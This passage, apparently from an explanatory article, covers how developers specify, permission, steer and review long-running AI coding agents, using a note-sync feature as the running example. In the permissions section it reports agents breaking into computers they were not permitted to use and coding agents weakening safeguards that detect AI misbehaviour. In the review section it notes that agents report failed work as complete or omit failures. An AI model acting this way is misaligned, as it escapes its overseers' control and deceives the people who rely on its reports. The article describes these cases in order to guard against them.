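Before changing how the server stores notes, or if two of these
rules conflict.

STOP WHEN
All five checks pass, or one check still fails after three
different fixes, or the run has cost $40 or taken four hours.
End with a list of what is unfinished, what you could not test
and anything that was missing.
```

The first constraint settles the question that the short request left to the agent, and checks 1 and 2 make the answer testable. The specification doesn't name a database or describe the code that merges edits, because the agent can choose those once it has seen the project. The stopping conditions define when the agent may stop without succeeding. With only the five checks, the agent would have to keep trying or find a reason to call the job done.

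Choi used similar parts for the 25-hour Codex run, including a list of things not to build, so that the agent would not "build something impressive but wrong". A separate status file recorded finished milestones, decisions and their reasons, known faults and instructions for trying the program. Choi could leave for hours and then read it to find out what had happened. Codex also has a planning mode, in which the agent proposes steps and asks questions before it starts. This helps a user who doesn't yet know what to specify.

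A developer can write a detailed request and still ask for the wrong thing. If someone edits a shopping list on two phones all week, the rule about conflicting copies could leave them with a dozen versions. The agent would have followed its instructions and passed every check, and the developer would notice the problem only by using the app. The developer should also keep a sixth check hidden outside the project folder, such as a test with three devices, and run it at the end.

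### Setting permissions and a budget

People who write and run every command themselves seldom have to think about permissions. With an agent, they have to decide in advance which files it can change, whether it can reach the internet and whether it can release anything to users.

Claude Code asks before each action by default. This is impractical in a run with hundreds of commands, and someone who has clicked "approve" 200 times is unlikely to read the next request closely. A better approach is to allow harmless actions and require approval for those that are hard to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 500 calls would require about four approvals. Claude made these classifications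 from limited information, so the true share could be different.

For offline sync, the developer could give the agent a separate copy of the code and a test server with invented notes, but no password for the real server. A mistake could then ruin the test data without deleting anyone's notes.

Written instructions alone do not reliably limit what agents do. In an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, agents broke into computers they were not supposed to use. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for detecting problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. The note-taking app's developer should therefore make the existing tests read-only, so that check 5 does not depend on the agent following instructions.

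A spending limit protects against an agent that repeats itself without making progress. But a limit that is too low can cut off a productive run, and the developer then has to pay for another agent to understand the half-finished code. Setting the first limit at an early milestone, such as storing notes on the phone, lets the developer look at some working code before paying for the rest.

### Steering during the run

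People who write code by hand correct small mistakes continually. People who use an agent make corrections when it stops to ask something or when they interrupt it. Anthropic's February study measured both in Claude Code, using data from late 2025 and early 2026.

The median stretch of work, from Claude starting to stopping, lasted about 45 seconds. But by early January, one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes in late September. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that existing models could already work alone for longer than people let them. This is plausible, but longer stretches can also mean that users set bigger jobs or that the agent works more slowly. The 45-minute figure fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

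People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of stretches compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. This fits the figures, since a user who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. But the figures don't show how closely anyone watched during the 91% of stretches without an interruption. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the beginning than those who stopped using it.

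Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical facts or corrections (32% of interruptions). They also interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), but rarely to change the requirements (5%). When Claude stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%) or to ask for a missing password or other access (12%). A fuller request would have prevented many of these stops.

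Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. These questions are useful if someone is there to answer them. During an overnight run, a question can leave the agent idle until morning, but an agent that never asks has to guess. The "ask first" section of the offline sync request limits questions to decisions that would be hard to reverse.

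Complex work also gets less supervision at each step. On Anthropic's API, which companies use to build their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step of a long task is impractical, but mistakes in one are harder to notice later.

Corrections can get lost too. If the developer types "use the server's version number" in hour two, the harness may drop that message when it shortens the conversation in hour five. Adding the correction to the specification file makes it much more likely to last.

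### Why review becomes the bottleneck

Better agents reduce the time people spend on repairs, but they don't directly reduce the time needed for requests and reviews. In the first row of the table, an agent that always succeeded would still take up 45 minutes of the developer's time per job, so the developer could handle about ten jobs in an eight-hour day. Using faster agents, or more of them, would not raise that number.

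OpenAI's researchers may be close to such a limit. The Rundown AI reports that in October, more than two-thirds of them averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. At 5.7 workdays of agent time per researcher each day, a researcher who only reviewed would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. Much of that agent time, such as hours spent monitoring a training run, may produce nothing that needs close reading, but researchers also have other things to do.

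If agents finish 16 changes a day and the developer can handle 10, 30 changes will be waiting after a five-day week. The developer can let them wait, delegate less or review less carefully. If changes wait, later ones may alter the same files and make the older ones harder to merge. Reviewing less carefully keeps the queue short, but it lets through faults that the agents will then build on.

Scientists report a similar shift. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they spent most of that time on more research, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI output. These are their own estimates and cover many uses of AI besides coding.

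People can save time by checking some work more closely than the rest. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that academic scientists using ChatGPT asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. The developer of the note-taking app could similarly glance at a new icon but read every line that deletes or overwrites a note.

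### What a reviewer can rely on

A programmer reviewing a colleague's work can ask why they did something and usually knows which parts the colleague finds difficult. An agent's closing message is a less reliable guide, because agents often report failed work as complete. They can also mislead a reviewer by leaving out something that went wrong, even if everything they report is true.

For example, a missing file could make the review of offline sync unreliable. Check 4 needs a sample database from the current version of the app. If the developer forgot to include it, the agent might create a small database, confirm that it opens and report that the database check passed. The new database would contain none of the oddly formatted notes that real users have saved over the years. The developer asked for a list of "anything that was missing", but the agent may still leave the sample database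 off it.

The harness's log is more reliable than the closing message, because the harness records each command and its output as the run happens. A failed attempt to open the sample database would appear there even if the agent never mentioned it. The developer doesn't have to read hours of log to find it, and might review the work like this:

1. Run all the checks on a clean copy of the project, including the one the agent never saw.
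2. List the files that changed. A change to the login code or an existing test breaks the instructions, whatever the reason.
3. Search the log for failed commands and missing files, and see what the agent did next.
4. Read the code that merges, deletes and overwrites notes.
5. Use the app on two phones for ten minutes, switching the connection on and off.

The first three steps are quick and need little judgement, so the developer can reject a bad attempt before spending time on the code. At the fifth step, the developer may discover that the specification was wrong. None of the steps shows that the work is free of faults, and a second agent could help by looking for cases the developer missed. The second agent's report needs evidence too, such as a failing test.

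### Answering for the result

Before agents, the person who submitted a change had normally written it and could explain it. With an agent, the submitter is still responsible for the change but may never have read most of it. If the change causes an app's sync to delete a customer's notes, the customer will complain to the company, and the agent's report of success won't excuse the failure.

Anthropic has described one way to divide responsibility between Claude and an engineer. According to The Rundown AI, Claude found why a data pipeline had broken, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer made the final decision, but that is a safeguard only if the engineer has the time and knowledge to refuse, and someone with 30 such requests waiting may approve them all.

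A team can also lose track of who is responsible. The person who wrote the request may assume a colleague will review the code, while the colleague assumes the requester has tried it out. The team can avoid this by making one person responsible for each change before the run starts. That person also needs a way to undo the change. For offline sync, this could mean releasing it to a few users first and keeping a backup of their notes.

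### Losing skill or gaining reach

People who can direct agents may be able to do work they couldn't do before. An accountant who knows how a set of books must balance can now build a tool to check them without knowing how to program. In Claude Code sessions that produced code, users in software-related jobs achieved what Anthropic calls verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for users in other occupations. Verified success means that a model classified the session as successful and found at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests, saved changes or the user's explicit confirmation.

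Users' knowledge of the task mattered more than their occupation. Users who seemed to be novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Novices also gave up more often when something went wrong. They failed without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Deep expertise apparently adds only a little to the benefit of a working knowledge of the subject.

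A model rated users' expertise from the same conversation used to judge success, so a session that goes badly can make the user look less expert. For example, one sign it looked for was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. The measure of success can also overstate how well people who can't read code did, because they may be satisfied with a program that passes its tests but has a serious fault.

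The opposite worry is that people who stop writing code will gradually lose the knowledge they need to review it. Programmers learn how systems fail partly by fixing them, and the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers presumably get help faster from agents, but they may learn less about how their colleagues' systems work.

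Programmers have given up skills before without much harm. Few can write the processor instructions a compiler produces, and few need to. But an established compiler almost never translates a program incorrectly, whereas agents still fail often and need someone who can find out why. Whether people can safely forget how to do a kind of work depends largely on how reliable agents become at it.

Anthropic's data cannot settle the matter because they cover only seven months and include nobody working without an agent. A better test would give programmers the same faulty code to review each year, without help, and compare heavy users of agents with people who still write most of their own code. Until then, the developer of the note-taking app could do some of the harder work themselves, such as writing the code that merges conflicting notes, since that is the code they most need to understand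 if a user's text disappears.
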